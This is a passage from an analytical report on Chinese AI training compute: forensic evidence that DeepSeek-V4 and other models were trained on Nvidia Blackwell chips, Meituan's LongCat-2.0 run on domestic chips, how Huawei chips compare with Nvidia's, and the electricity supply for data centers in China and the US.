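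### What trained DeepSeek-V4

When DeepSeek released V4, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascends. That could mean pre-training or only the later stages, which are much more like inference. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could have served its users and done much of the later training, but finds no proof that they did the pre-training.

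Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models.

The strongest evidence on V4 comes from a study that Unemployment Labs published on 12 November 2026. It relies on a side effect of how developers start a training run. They first fill the model with random numbers, which a generator called Philox produces from a starting number, the seed. A chip splits this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each random number ends up in the model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 cores for Nvidia's Hopper chips. For its Blackwell chips, it lists 148 for the B200 and B300 and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

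Training overwrites most of the random numbers, but some survive. iXBT gives the example of parameters for words and symbols that never appeared in the training data. Because these companies publish their models' weights (the parameter values), the researchers could search for the seed and core count that reproduced the surviving numbers. They tried about 6 trillion combinations.

V4-Flash matched 148 cores and V4-Pro matched 152. On a physical B300, the researchers regenerated 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, and 445 were identical to the last bit. An H100 reproduced none of the rows exactly. For DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The study also found Blackwell patterns in Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash, while earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips. The method agreed with the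 developer's own account for all 24 models whose hardware was public.

The match is hard to dispute, but it identifies only the chip that generated the starting values. A developer could generate them on one Blackwell and then train on something else, though it is hard to see why, since developers normally generate them as the first step of the run, on the machines that do the rest. The pattern can also cover only part of a model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has Hopper-era weights with a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

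The researchers found one other possible source, AMD's MI300X, which could be configured to imitate the Blackwell pattern. They ruled it out for V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five models.

Outside checks are still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, notes that the public code covers only five sets of weights and omits V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but both companies compete with the models' developers.

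The chip counts are the weakest part of the study. iXBT reported 4,500 Blackwells for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for five runs together. The figures in Unemployment Labs' own table are lower, totaling between 6,600 and 9,250. The group revised the study on 12 November, which may explain the difference. Unemployment Labs isn't confident in the counts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). If K3 used 4,500 chips for two and a half months, its training would have taken 2.3e25 FLOP, close to Cunningham's estimate.

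The study can't show where the chips were or who owned them. Renting Blackwells abroad was legal when these companies trained the models, so a match doesn't show smuggling. But in July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s and using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

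DeepSeek therefore most likely pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, and may have used Huawei chips for some of the later training. Other large developers haven't moved to Blackwells. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips.

### How the estimates go wrong

The easiest mistake in estimating training compute is to use a model's total parameters instead of its active ones. With 35 trillion tokens, using K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters would give 5.9e26 FLOP, which is 27 times too high and more than the figure for Grok-3.

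The token formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. In V3's run, all the work after pre-training and the extension to longer inputs, including reinforcement learning, took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Newer models that reason at length before answering need far more reinforcement learning.

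Reinforcement learning also keeps chips less busy, because most of it is generating text. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% in one part of their article and 1 to 10% in another. If a developer pre-trains for 75 days at 35% utilization, then spends another 75 days on reinforcement learning at 10%, the second stage doubles the time on the chips but adds only 29% to the FLOP. A run with a small FLOP total can therefore still occupy a cluster for months.

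The 2.788 million chip-hours also leave out synthetic data, the text that one model generates to train another. In the final stage of V3's training, DeepSeek taught it to imitate the reasoning of a model from its R1 series. The figure covers V3's official training, so it presumably excludes the computing used to build that R1 model.

Figures for final training runs leave out failed attempts and experiments, which are the largest omission. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of a program's total computing, in line with Denain and Wu's shares for two of their three companies. American figures leave out the same work, and OpenAI's final-run share was the lowest of the three, so comparing final runs may understate how much more computing the American developers use.

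## Training large models on Chinese chips

Multiplying the number of Ascend chips by their peak speed gives their theoretical computing capacity, but it doesn't show whether they could all be used to train one model. Huawei and the Chinese company Meituan have both reported training runs of about 1e25 FLOP on Chinese chips, roughly the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No developer has reported a run on Chinese chips ten times that size, and almost all the evidence for the existing runs comes from the companies that carried them out.

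### What training needs besides fast chips

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Training stores each parameter with extra numbers that guide its next adjustment, and the parameter and these numbers together take up roughly 10 bytes. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes, which would fill 250 chips of 64 gigabytes each, and intermediate results need additional memory.

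Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes several ways developers split the work. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text, with almost no overhead. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, so some chips wait for earlier layers to finish. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so the chips must combine partial results within every layer, which requires very fast links. Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, which sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

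Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model is dense, meaning that every token uses all 135 billion parameters. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei ran 128 copies of the model on 64 chips each. The eight chips in a machine split each matrix among them, and each of the eight machines handled a block of layers, so only the links inside a machine had to be very fast. The chips initially spent 30% of their time waiting between blocks of layers, which Huawei's engineers cut to 7%. Further changes brought utilization to 52%, higher than Meta's 38% for Llama 3.1 405B.

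Software can matter as much as the links between chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. With the publicly available settings, utilization was under 12%. Communication took 52% of the chips' working time. DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method that lets the model read only selected parts of a long input, took about a quarter of the rest, and the arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chip moved data. The team rearranged the work and rewrote the slowest routines, which raised utilization to 34%, so the same chips did almost three times as much training as before.

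A developer with weaker chips needs more of them and so has more failures. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure about every five hours, and a cluster of 50,000 about every 53 minutes. After a failure, operators usually restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and lose the work done since. Other faults corrupt data without stopping the run. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study by Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls this silent data corruption a critical bottleneck because engineers often can't tell a faulty chip from a software bug.

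### Supernodes

Huawei makes up for weak single chips by linking many of them so closely that they work almost like one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 supernode joins 384 Ascend 910Cs for a combined peak of 288 petaFLOP per second, compared with about 160 for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells at the B200's speed. The supernode also has 49 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and everything needed to train it, so the heaviest traffic can stay on the fast links inside the supernode.

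Huawei's links still have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink, according to Blablová and Rahman, who also note weaker support in common machine learning software. Cunningham estimates that 42 supernodes draw 23 megawatts, or about 550 kilowatts each. The Nvidia rack draws roughly 144 kilowatts by the doubling rule from the first section, so the supernode uses about 3.8 times the power for 1.8 times the peak speed.

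Huawei plans much larger supernodes. In 2025 it announced the Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, with up to 15,488. At 30% utilization and with no interruptions, one full Atlas 950 could finish a training run of 1e25 FLOP in 47 days without sending any traffic outside the supernode. To build one, Huawei first has to obtain the memory for 8,192 chips.

### LongCat-2.0

The largest claimed training run on Chinese chips is by Meituan, a food delivery company that started its LongCat model team in 2023. In June 2026, Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained and deployed the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

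Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The token formula turns this into training compute:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0e25 FLOP

An Ascend 910B has a peak speed of 3.8e14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, it does about 9.8e18 useful FLOP a day, so the run takes about 1 million chip-days, or 20 days on 50,000 chips.

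Cunningham arrives at 1.7 million accelerator-days and 33 days. The difference is lost time, since Cunningham assumes that the cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time, and 1.7 million corresponds to 60%. That allowance may be too generous, because it includes communication delays, which the 30% already covers. (The 30% comes from Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) says Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascends. It is a different model from the dense Pangu Ultra.)

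Meituan reported a training run of more than a month on over 50,000 chips, according to *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's post by the browser company Tabbit. If all the chips ran for the whole month, they averaged at most about 20% of peak performance, including interruptions. A month on 50,000 chips is 36 million chip-hours, but the model card's figure of "millions of accelerator-hours" is too vague to refine the estimate.

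LongCat used more than twice as many accelerator-days as Pangu Ultra for slightly less computation, about 1e25 FLOP compared with 1.1e25. At 52% utilization, Pangu Ultra's 8,192 chips would have needed about 76 days, or 0.6 million accelerator-days. Some of the gap arises because LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication than a dense one, but LongCat also has nearly twelve times as many parameters.

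Meituan designed the model around its chips. It put 135 billion parameters into a table that stores common sequences of tokens, so the chips look up some information instead of calculating it. It split the work in six ways, one of which applies only to that table. Grouping up to 48 machines into each supernode raised throughput by about 30%. Meituan also describes automatic recovery from faults and checks for flipped bits in memory, and says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state. It claims to have cut failures by more than 70%, but this is hard to judge without the original failure rate.

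### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan has not named the chipmaker. It said memory was its main bottleneck because each accelerator had much less than an Nvidia H800, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*. The H800 has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the newer 950s, and concludes that Meituan probably used the 910B, which has 64, or something similar.

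Others infer that Meituan used Huawei's 910C. Tabbit reports that they point to Meituan's acknowledgment of Huawei's communication library, but this suggests that Huawei made the chips without showing which one Meituan used. The supernodes are better evidence for the 910C because each has 48 machines with eight chips each, or 384 chips, the same number as a CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs.

Both inferences could be right. A 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and Meituan may have counted each die as an accelerator. In that case it would have used about 25,000 910Cs. The estimate of the run's length would hardly change, since each die is about as fast as a 910B.

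No outsider has confirmed which chips were used, how long the run lasted or that it had no rollbacks. The Decoder's *Meituan’s LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted at the launch that the model could not yet be downloaded, which made checking difficult. Tabbit now lists the weights as released. Unemployment Labs' method, which matches random numbers surviving in a model's weights to a chip, might therefore detect a run that started on Nvidia hardware, though finding no match wouldn't prove that the chips were Chinese.

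### DeepSeek's failed attempt

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. The company reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software than Nvidia's.

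The two accounts are compatible. Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 almost a year later, after Huawei and its customers had had more time to fix the software, and Meituan adapted the model to the hardware. A company in a hurry to release a strong model has less reason to do that extra work if it can still get Nvidia chips, and the Blackwell patterns in DeepSeek-V4 suggest that DeepSeek could get them.

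### Do four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's?

The four-to-one ratio comes from the leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in July 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated the company's Huawei chips with a quarter as many Nvidia B-series chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused its next funding round and that the leak frustrated Liang, which suggests that the meeting took place but doesn't confirm the transcript's wording.

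Cunningham tested the ratio by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, one of the fastest Blackwells:

| Comparison | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 |

Four to one is therefore a reasonable, somewhat cautious ratio for inference. Inference is less demanding for Huawei because producing each token depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where the 950DT trails by only a factor of two. The inference figure comes from Cunningham's own model of the two systems. Comparison with a GB300 rack benchmark gave a wider range of three to five Ascends, even though the test conditions favored Nvidia.

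The training ratio is less certain. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3, at 2.4e25 FLOP, while 50,000 GB300s "could theoretically" finish in about five. Peak speed accounts for a factor of five. The rest has to come from the Ascends delivering a smaller share of their 8-bit peak, about 11% on those numbers, compared with about 22% for the GB300s. But the 49-day estimate allows for failures, and the five-day estimate seems to allow for fewer.

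Published utilization figures differ by much less than a factor of two. Ascends reached 30% on Pangu Ultra MoE and 34% in the Shenzhen team's work, and DeepSeek's H800s reached about 35% on V3, all probably measured against 16-bit peaks. These figures leave out most of the time lost to breakdowns, and Ascends may lose much more time that way. Five to one is a fair estimate for a cluster that runs smoothly, and eight or ten to one for a cluster that often stops. The 910C's ratio on paper is worse than the 950DT's, at nearly seven to one, because the 910C can't train in the 8-bit format.

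Even at the worse ratio, a developer could train a model of K3's size on Ascends. Cunningham estimates that the training would take 33 to 146 days on 50,000 950DTs, and 27,000 would be enough to finish in 90 days. Experiments and later training would raise the requirement to between 50,000 and 100,000 chips for much of a year.

### What the extra chips cost in electricity

Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300. Since the GB300 generates roughly three times as many tokens, it must draw about three times as much power. That makes it possible to convert the chip ratios into electricity:

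| Task | 950DTs per GB300 | Electricity compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 | about the same |
| Training, equal utilization | 5 | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Training, Cunningham's ratio | 8 to 10 | 2.4 to 3.4 times |

The older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT. In the first section's example, a training run of 1e27 FLOP would need 620 megawatts on 910Cs and 290 on B200s, assuming equal utilization. Over 100 days, the 330-megawatt difference adds up to about 790 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $48 million, less than 1% of the roughly $6 billion price of the 440,000 910Cs in 2025. If the 910Cs achieved only half the B200s' utilization, as Cunningham's training estimate implies, the run would need twice as many of them and about 1,240 megawatts.

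The difficulty is finding a site with that much power. Runs of today's size need far less. If LongCat ran on 25,000 910Cs, its cluster drew about 36 megawatts.

### Where Chinese chips are used now

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, looked for signs of chip use in postings from six companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. They concluded that these companies use domestic chips for inference, for training small models, and for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Zhipu trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters.

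The job postings show which skills companies want, but not how many chips they have. ByteDance, for example, sought an engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia chips, as well as people with experience of Ascend and Cambricon. The study concluded that Chinese labs rarely pre-train large models on domestic chips, but it did not cover Meituan, whose run is the clearest exception. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) surveyed the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that had documented training on Ascends.

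Inference also suits these chips for practical reasons. A whole model fits in one supernode, and a breakdown interrupts only the users that supernode was serving. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, Huawei had DeepSeek-V4 running on Ascends on the day the model was released, while Nvidia's inference software handled the model poorly. Much of post-training resembles inference, so it suits these chips too.

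Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. By the same estimate, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips could realistically handle 11 to 17 trillion if most of the traffic went to the smaller V4-Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if all of it went to V4-Pro. Serving customers on Ascends frees Nvidia chips for training, so Ascends can allow a larger training run without being used in it, provided the freed chips are at one site.

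## Electricity for AI data centers in China

Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same training, but this limits a run only if the developer can't get enough power. China as a whole has plenty of power for its AI chips. A site drawing 1 gigawatt (GW) could run about 710,000 Ascend 910Cs at 1.4 kilowatts each, more than the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts in all of China. A developer still needs enough power at one site by the time its chips arrive, and it is harder to check whether developers have this.

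### Capacity and output

China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, according to the National Energy Administration, which oversees the power sector. That was about 540 GW, or 16.1%, more than a year earlier. Solar made up 315 GW of the additions and wind 119 GW, both records, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) reported that the total had reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026.

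| | End of 2025 | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,200 GW | 1,330 GW |
| Wind | 640 GW | 710 GW |
| All other plants | 2,050 GW | 2,120 GW |
| Total | 3,890 GW | 4,160 GW |

These figures are nameplate capacity, the most that each plant can produce in ideal conditions. Wind and solar were 47.3% of capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Wind and solar therefore averaged about 270 GW, or 16% of their nameplate capacity over the year.

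Firm supply comes from plants that can run when operators need them. Most of it is thermal capacity, mainly coal-fired, which grew 6% in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). Hydroelectric and nuclear plants make up most of the rest.

Developers in China added about 124 GW of solar capacity in the first ten months of 2026 (pv magazine, *Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2026), compared with 253 GW in the same months of 2025. But electricity use also grew slowly, by 3.7% over those months (Ekonomist, *Yapay zeka ve elektrikli araçlar Çin’in elektrik tüketimini artırdı*). The average plant ran for 2,406 hours, 214 fewer than a year before (Yicai, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%*, 2026). Some of that drop comes from the growing share of solar farms, which run for fewer hours than coal plants. The rest is probably spare capacity, since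 total capacity grew about three times as fast as consumption.

### What one training site would take

A 1 GW site is a tiny share of China's yearly additions by nameplate capacity. Firm supply and new data center connections are fairer comparisons:

| Added in a year | Amount | 1 GW site | 5 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generating capacity, 2025 | 540 GW | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Thermal capacity, 2025 | about 85 GW | 1.2% | 6% |
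| Average output of new wind and solar, 2025 | about 70 GW | 1.4% | 7% |
| Data center capacity | about 7 GW | 14% | 70% |

The last row uses a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese data center capacity would grow 30% in a year to 30 GW. This is the most demanding comparison because a site needs a substation, power lines and buildings as well as generation. China could easily generate enough power for a 5 GW site, but building and connecting the site would take up most of a year's growth in data center capacity at that pace.

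No known Chinese training run needs nearly this much power. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, which would draw about 220 megawatts if each chip used as much power as a 910C.

### How much data centers use

The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* projects that Chinese data centers will use about 175 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 170%. That implies a total of about 280 TWh. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, by the consultancy Rystad Energy, projects a similar total of 289 TWh, or 2.3% of national consumption.

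Other forecasts are more than twice as high. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) gives 774 TWh. IET, a British engineering institution, attributes this figure to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and puts it at about 6% of China's electricity consumption.

The NEA's forecast is closer to the high one. The agency expects computing to add about 100 TWh of demand each year from 2026 to 2030, a sixth of all growth, according to World Journal's *十五五算力需求飆升 中國料年增3個上海用電量*. Government estimates of data center demand in 2025 range from 150 to 200 TWh, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025). Five years of such growth would bring the total to 650 to 700 TWh by 2030.

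The estimates differ partly in what they include. In the NEA's monthly statistics, internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44%, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. That is about 100 TWh a year, close to the IEA's figure for 2024. The category probably leaves out some of the data centers that companies run for themselves. If the higher forecasts are right, data centers will compete with factories and electric cars for new supply, but even 774 TWh a year is an average of only 88 GW.

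### How power reaches a site

In China, the state plans the power supply and the location of large computing centers. Its energy plan for 2026 to 2030, published in June 2026, was the first to include AI's power demand, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). The Straits Times reports a target of 1,500 GW of new capacity over the five years, two-thirds of it renewable. State-owned companies, mainly State Grid and China Southern Grid, build and run the power lines.

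"East Data, West Compute", the national program launched in 2022, encourages companies to build data centers in the west, near large wind and solar farms. Ye explains that western centers handle work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backups, while eastern ones handle services that need a quick response. Training does not need a quick response either, so it suits the western hubs. Data services in Guizhou, one of these hubs, used 95% more electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global.

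Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, is an example of how the hubs are supposed to work. A solar farm there supplies data centers directly, and Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) described a 1.5 GW wind farm under construction 40 kilometres to the south, which would provide power for some of the night.

New data centers in the national hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, according to Invezz's *China data center capacity to double by 2030 driven by AI, HPC* (2026). A 1 GW site would need an average of 800 MW from those sources. At the 16% average output calculated above, that would take about 5 GW of wind and solar farms, plus batteries or grid power for calm nights. Western farms probably have a higher average output than the national average, which would reduce the capacity needed.

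Evidence is weakest on how long data centers in China wait for a grid connection. The IEA says a data center can open in two to three years, while the wider energy system takes longer to expand, but it gives no separate figure for China. The best indirect evidence is that China was adding roughly 7 GW of data centers a year, which would be hard if sites typically waited many years to connect.

Some local governments also pay part of the electricity bill. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that subsidies were cutting bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers, as long as they used Chinese chips. The provinces offering the subsidies included Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, according to Wccftech, which also reported that the Chinese chips were 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, relays reports that technology companies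 had complained to regulators about the running costs of Huawei and Cambricon chips.

A chip that is half as efficient as an H20 uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the electricity price brings its electricity cost back to that of an H20. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, however. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site running all year would pay about $530 million for electricity, and the subsidy would save it up to $265 million. The site's 710,000 Ascend 910Cs would have cost about $9.5 billion at 2025 prices. The subsidy therefore reduces the disadvantage of Chinese chips for a company that has a choice, but it does not help Huawei make more of them.

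### Distance, coal, water and local shortages

China's surplus is not always near its data centers. Wood Mackenzie expects three provinces near the coast, Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang, to have a combined data center demand of 148 TWh by 2030, but wind and solar resources are mostly in the north and west. Ye reports that the cost of long-distance transmission and the uneven output of wind and solar farms make it difficult to trade green power between provinces. When lines are full or demand is low, grid operators order wind and solar farms to produce less. Invezz lists this curtailment and delays in connecting sites to the grid as risks to the 80% requirement.

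Eastern shortages are a more serious problem for inference than for training, which can move west.

Coal supplies nearly 70% of the electricity that Chinese data centers use today, mainly because most of them are in the east, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. The agency expects coal and renewables each to add nearly 90 TWh for data centers by 2030. These figures count the electricity that physically reaches the centers rather than what their contracts specify, so a center could meet a green-power rule on paper while using coal power at night. Relying on coal increases emissions, but it also keeps the centers supplied when there is no wind.

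Water is a tighter constraint in the dry west, where data center cooling competes with other uses for it. Ye notes that Ningxia and Gansu, as well as Beijing, require data centers to use water more efficiently and are closing inefficient ones.

China had a series of power cuts in 2021 and 2022, which prompted much of the later construction. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, expected supply to be balanced overall in 2026 but tight in some regions in summer, according to Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*. Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) want data centers to move non-urgent work to hours when renewable power is abundant. Training is poorly suited to this, because a developer that is short of chips loses computing time whenever they stop.

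### Idle computing centers

Local governments built some of China's computing centers before they had customers for them, and there is no reliable count of how many are underused. Rystad Energy reports a national target for data centers to fill at least 60% of their capacity by the end of 2025, which suggests that many were below that level.

Consumption figures also suggest that China's data centers have spare capacity. Rystad estimates that data centers accounted for 1.2% of China's electricity use in 2025, or about 125 TWh. That is an average of 14 GW, less than half of the 32 GW of capacity it counts at the end of the year. Some of the gap is normal, since servers rarely run at full power and part of the capacity was new. But if only 60% of the 32 GW were in use, the other 13 GW could power about 9 million H100s, five times the computing power that ChinaTalk counts on the mainland. The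 spare capacity is spread across many sites, and older buildings may be unable to cool dense racks of AI chips.

If an idle data center has power but no chips, chips are the scarce input. If it is full of chips that nobody wants to rent, China has enough weak or badly connected chips but too few good ones in large clusters. There may also be too few customers in that city. More electricity would not help in either case.

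### The 400 GW estimate

In the most quoted estimate of China's advantage, from November 2025, Hongcen Wei and other Goldman Sachs analysts expected China to have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times the expected power demand of the world's data centers (Energy Connects, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, 2025).

The analysts can't simply have subtracted peak demand from nameplate capacity. Demand peaked at 1,560 GW in August 2026, according to SMM, a metals-market firm, so that method would already give 2,600 GW. They must have discounted wind and solar heavily. A rough check is to leave out wind and solar altogether and vary the share of the other 2,120 GW that is available at the peak:

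| Share of other plants available | Supply at the peak | Spare above 1,560 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,120 GW | 560 GW |
| 90% | 1,910 GW | 350 GW |
| 80% | 1,700 GW | 140 GW |

Repairs, fuel shortages and low rivers all reduce the share of capacity available, and a drop from 90% to 80% removes more than half the surplus. Wind, solar and batteries would restore some of the surplus. Goldman's 400 GW estimate is therefore plausible but sensitive to assumptions about a bad week in summer.

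Some of this spare capacity is also needed as a reserve. Grids typically aim to keep at least 15% above peak demand, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). China's August 2026 peak was about 50 GW above the previous year's maximum. If the peak keeps rising by that much each year, it will reach about 1,760 GW in 2030, and a 15% reserve will be about 265 GW. Unless Goldman had already subtracted a reserve, that would leave only 135 GW of the 400 GW. The NEA's goal for 2030 is a minimum margin of just over 10% at the peak, or about 180 GW.

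A national total also doesn't show where the spare capacity is, and spare coal plants in one province may be of little use to a data center in another. For training runs, though, a rough estimate is enough. If it were ten times too high, China would still have 40 GW to spare, more than the combined capacity of all its data centers in 2025.

### How far cheap power can replace good chips

Cheap power can make up for chips' energy inefficiency but not for a shortage of chips. The example run of 1e27 FLOP would take 440,000 to 880,000 Ascend 910Cs, depending on their utilization, and up to 1,240 megawatts. Even 1,240 megawatts is less than a fifth of the data center capacity China was adding in a year, so a large developer with government support could probably get the power.

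The chips would be much harder to find than the power. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to about 700,000 to 900,000 910Cs, so this one run would occupy between half and all of that output. Running all of those chips would take only 1 to 1.25 GW. Cheap power also makes it worthwhile to keep old Nvidia chips running, but A100s make up too little of China's chip stock to matter much.

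Power could become a constraint if Chinese factories solved their memory problem. SMIC's expansion might eventually allow production of 12 million 910Cs a year, which would draw about 17 GW, more than twice the data center capacity that China was adding in a year. Even then, China would probably run short of grid connections before it ran short of power plants.

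## Whether power limits American developers

American data centers can wait years for a full grid connection, and the country's largest grid operator expects to fall short of its reliability standard in 2028. Yet the largest AI sites have kept growing. In November 2026 the biggest could draw about 1 gigawatt (GW) for its computing hardware, more than four times as much as the biggest in August 2024. Power shortages have delayed American developers and raised their costs, but there is little sign so far that they have limited the largest training runs.

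### Two queues for the grid

New power plants and new data centers both need approval to connect to the grid, and their waiting times are easily confused. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Delays are longer in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The time from application to operation there rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025, according to the University of Washington essay.

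*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that data centers wait up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. That figure is the maximum for the most crowded market, so it is weak evidence of how long a developer would wait elsewhere.

The queue for power plants affects data centers indirectly. The grid expert Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't reliably serve. Data centers may have to wait years for full service, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

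The clearest sign of a power limit would be chips sitting idle for lack of electricity. CSIS states that the largest cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already have, but an upper limit on the number of chips idle for this reason can only be inferred. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide weren't operating at the end of 2025. That total includes chips in transit or awaiting installation, so the number waiting only for power must be smaller.

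### The PJM auction

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for 2028/2029 had ended at $325 per megawatt-day, the highest price regulators allowed. PJM was still 6,831 megawatts, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction, in December 2025, also ended at the cap and left PJM about 6,500 megawatts short, its first shortfall across the whole region.

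PJM will have a reserve margin of 14.7%, below its target of 20%, according to Utility Dive. The auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new capacity, including 208 from upgrades to existing plants, while the forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts. PJM says the shortfall will leave it less room for error but doesn't necessarily mean it will fail to serve its customers.

The price cap keeps the auction from offering power plants as much as data center owners could pay. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 1 GW data center would pay about $119 million a year for capacity. The same site could hold about 710,000 H100s, which would cost about $18 billion at $25,000 each, so its owner could afford several times the capacity price. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges that such a cap can reduce investment and supply.

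Removing the cap wouldn't bring new power plants online by 2028 if they still had to wait in the connection queue. But data centers can buy power outside the auction. In June 2026 PJM began matching large customers with power suppliers for direct contracts, many of which would last ten years or more.

### The Texas pause and the national forecasts

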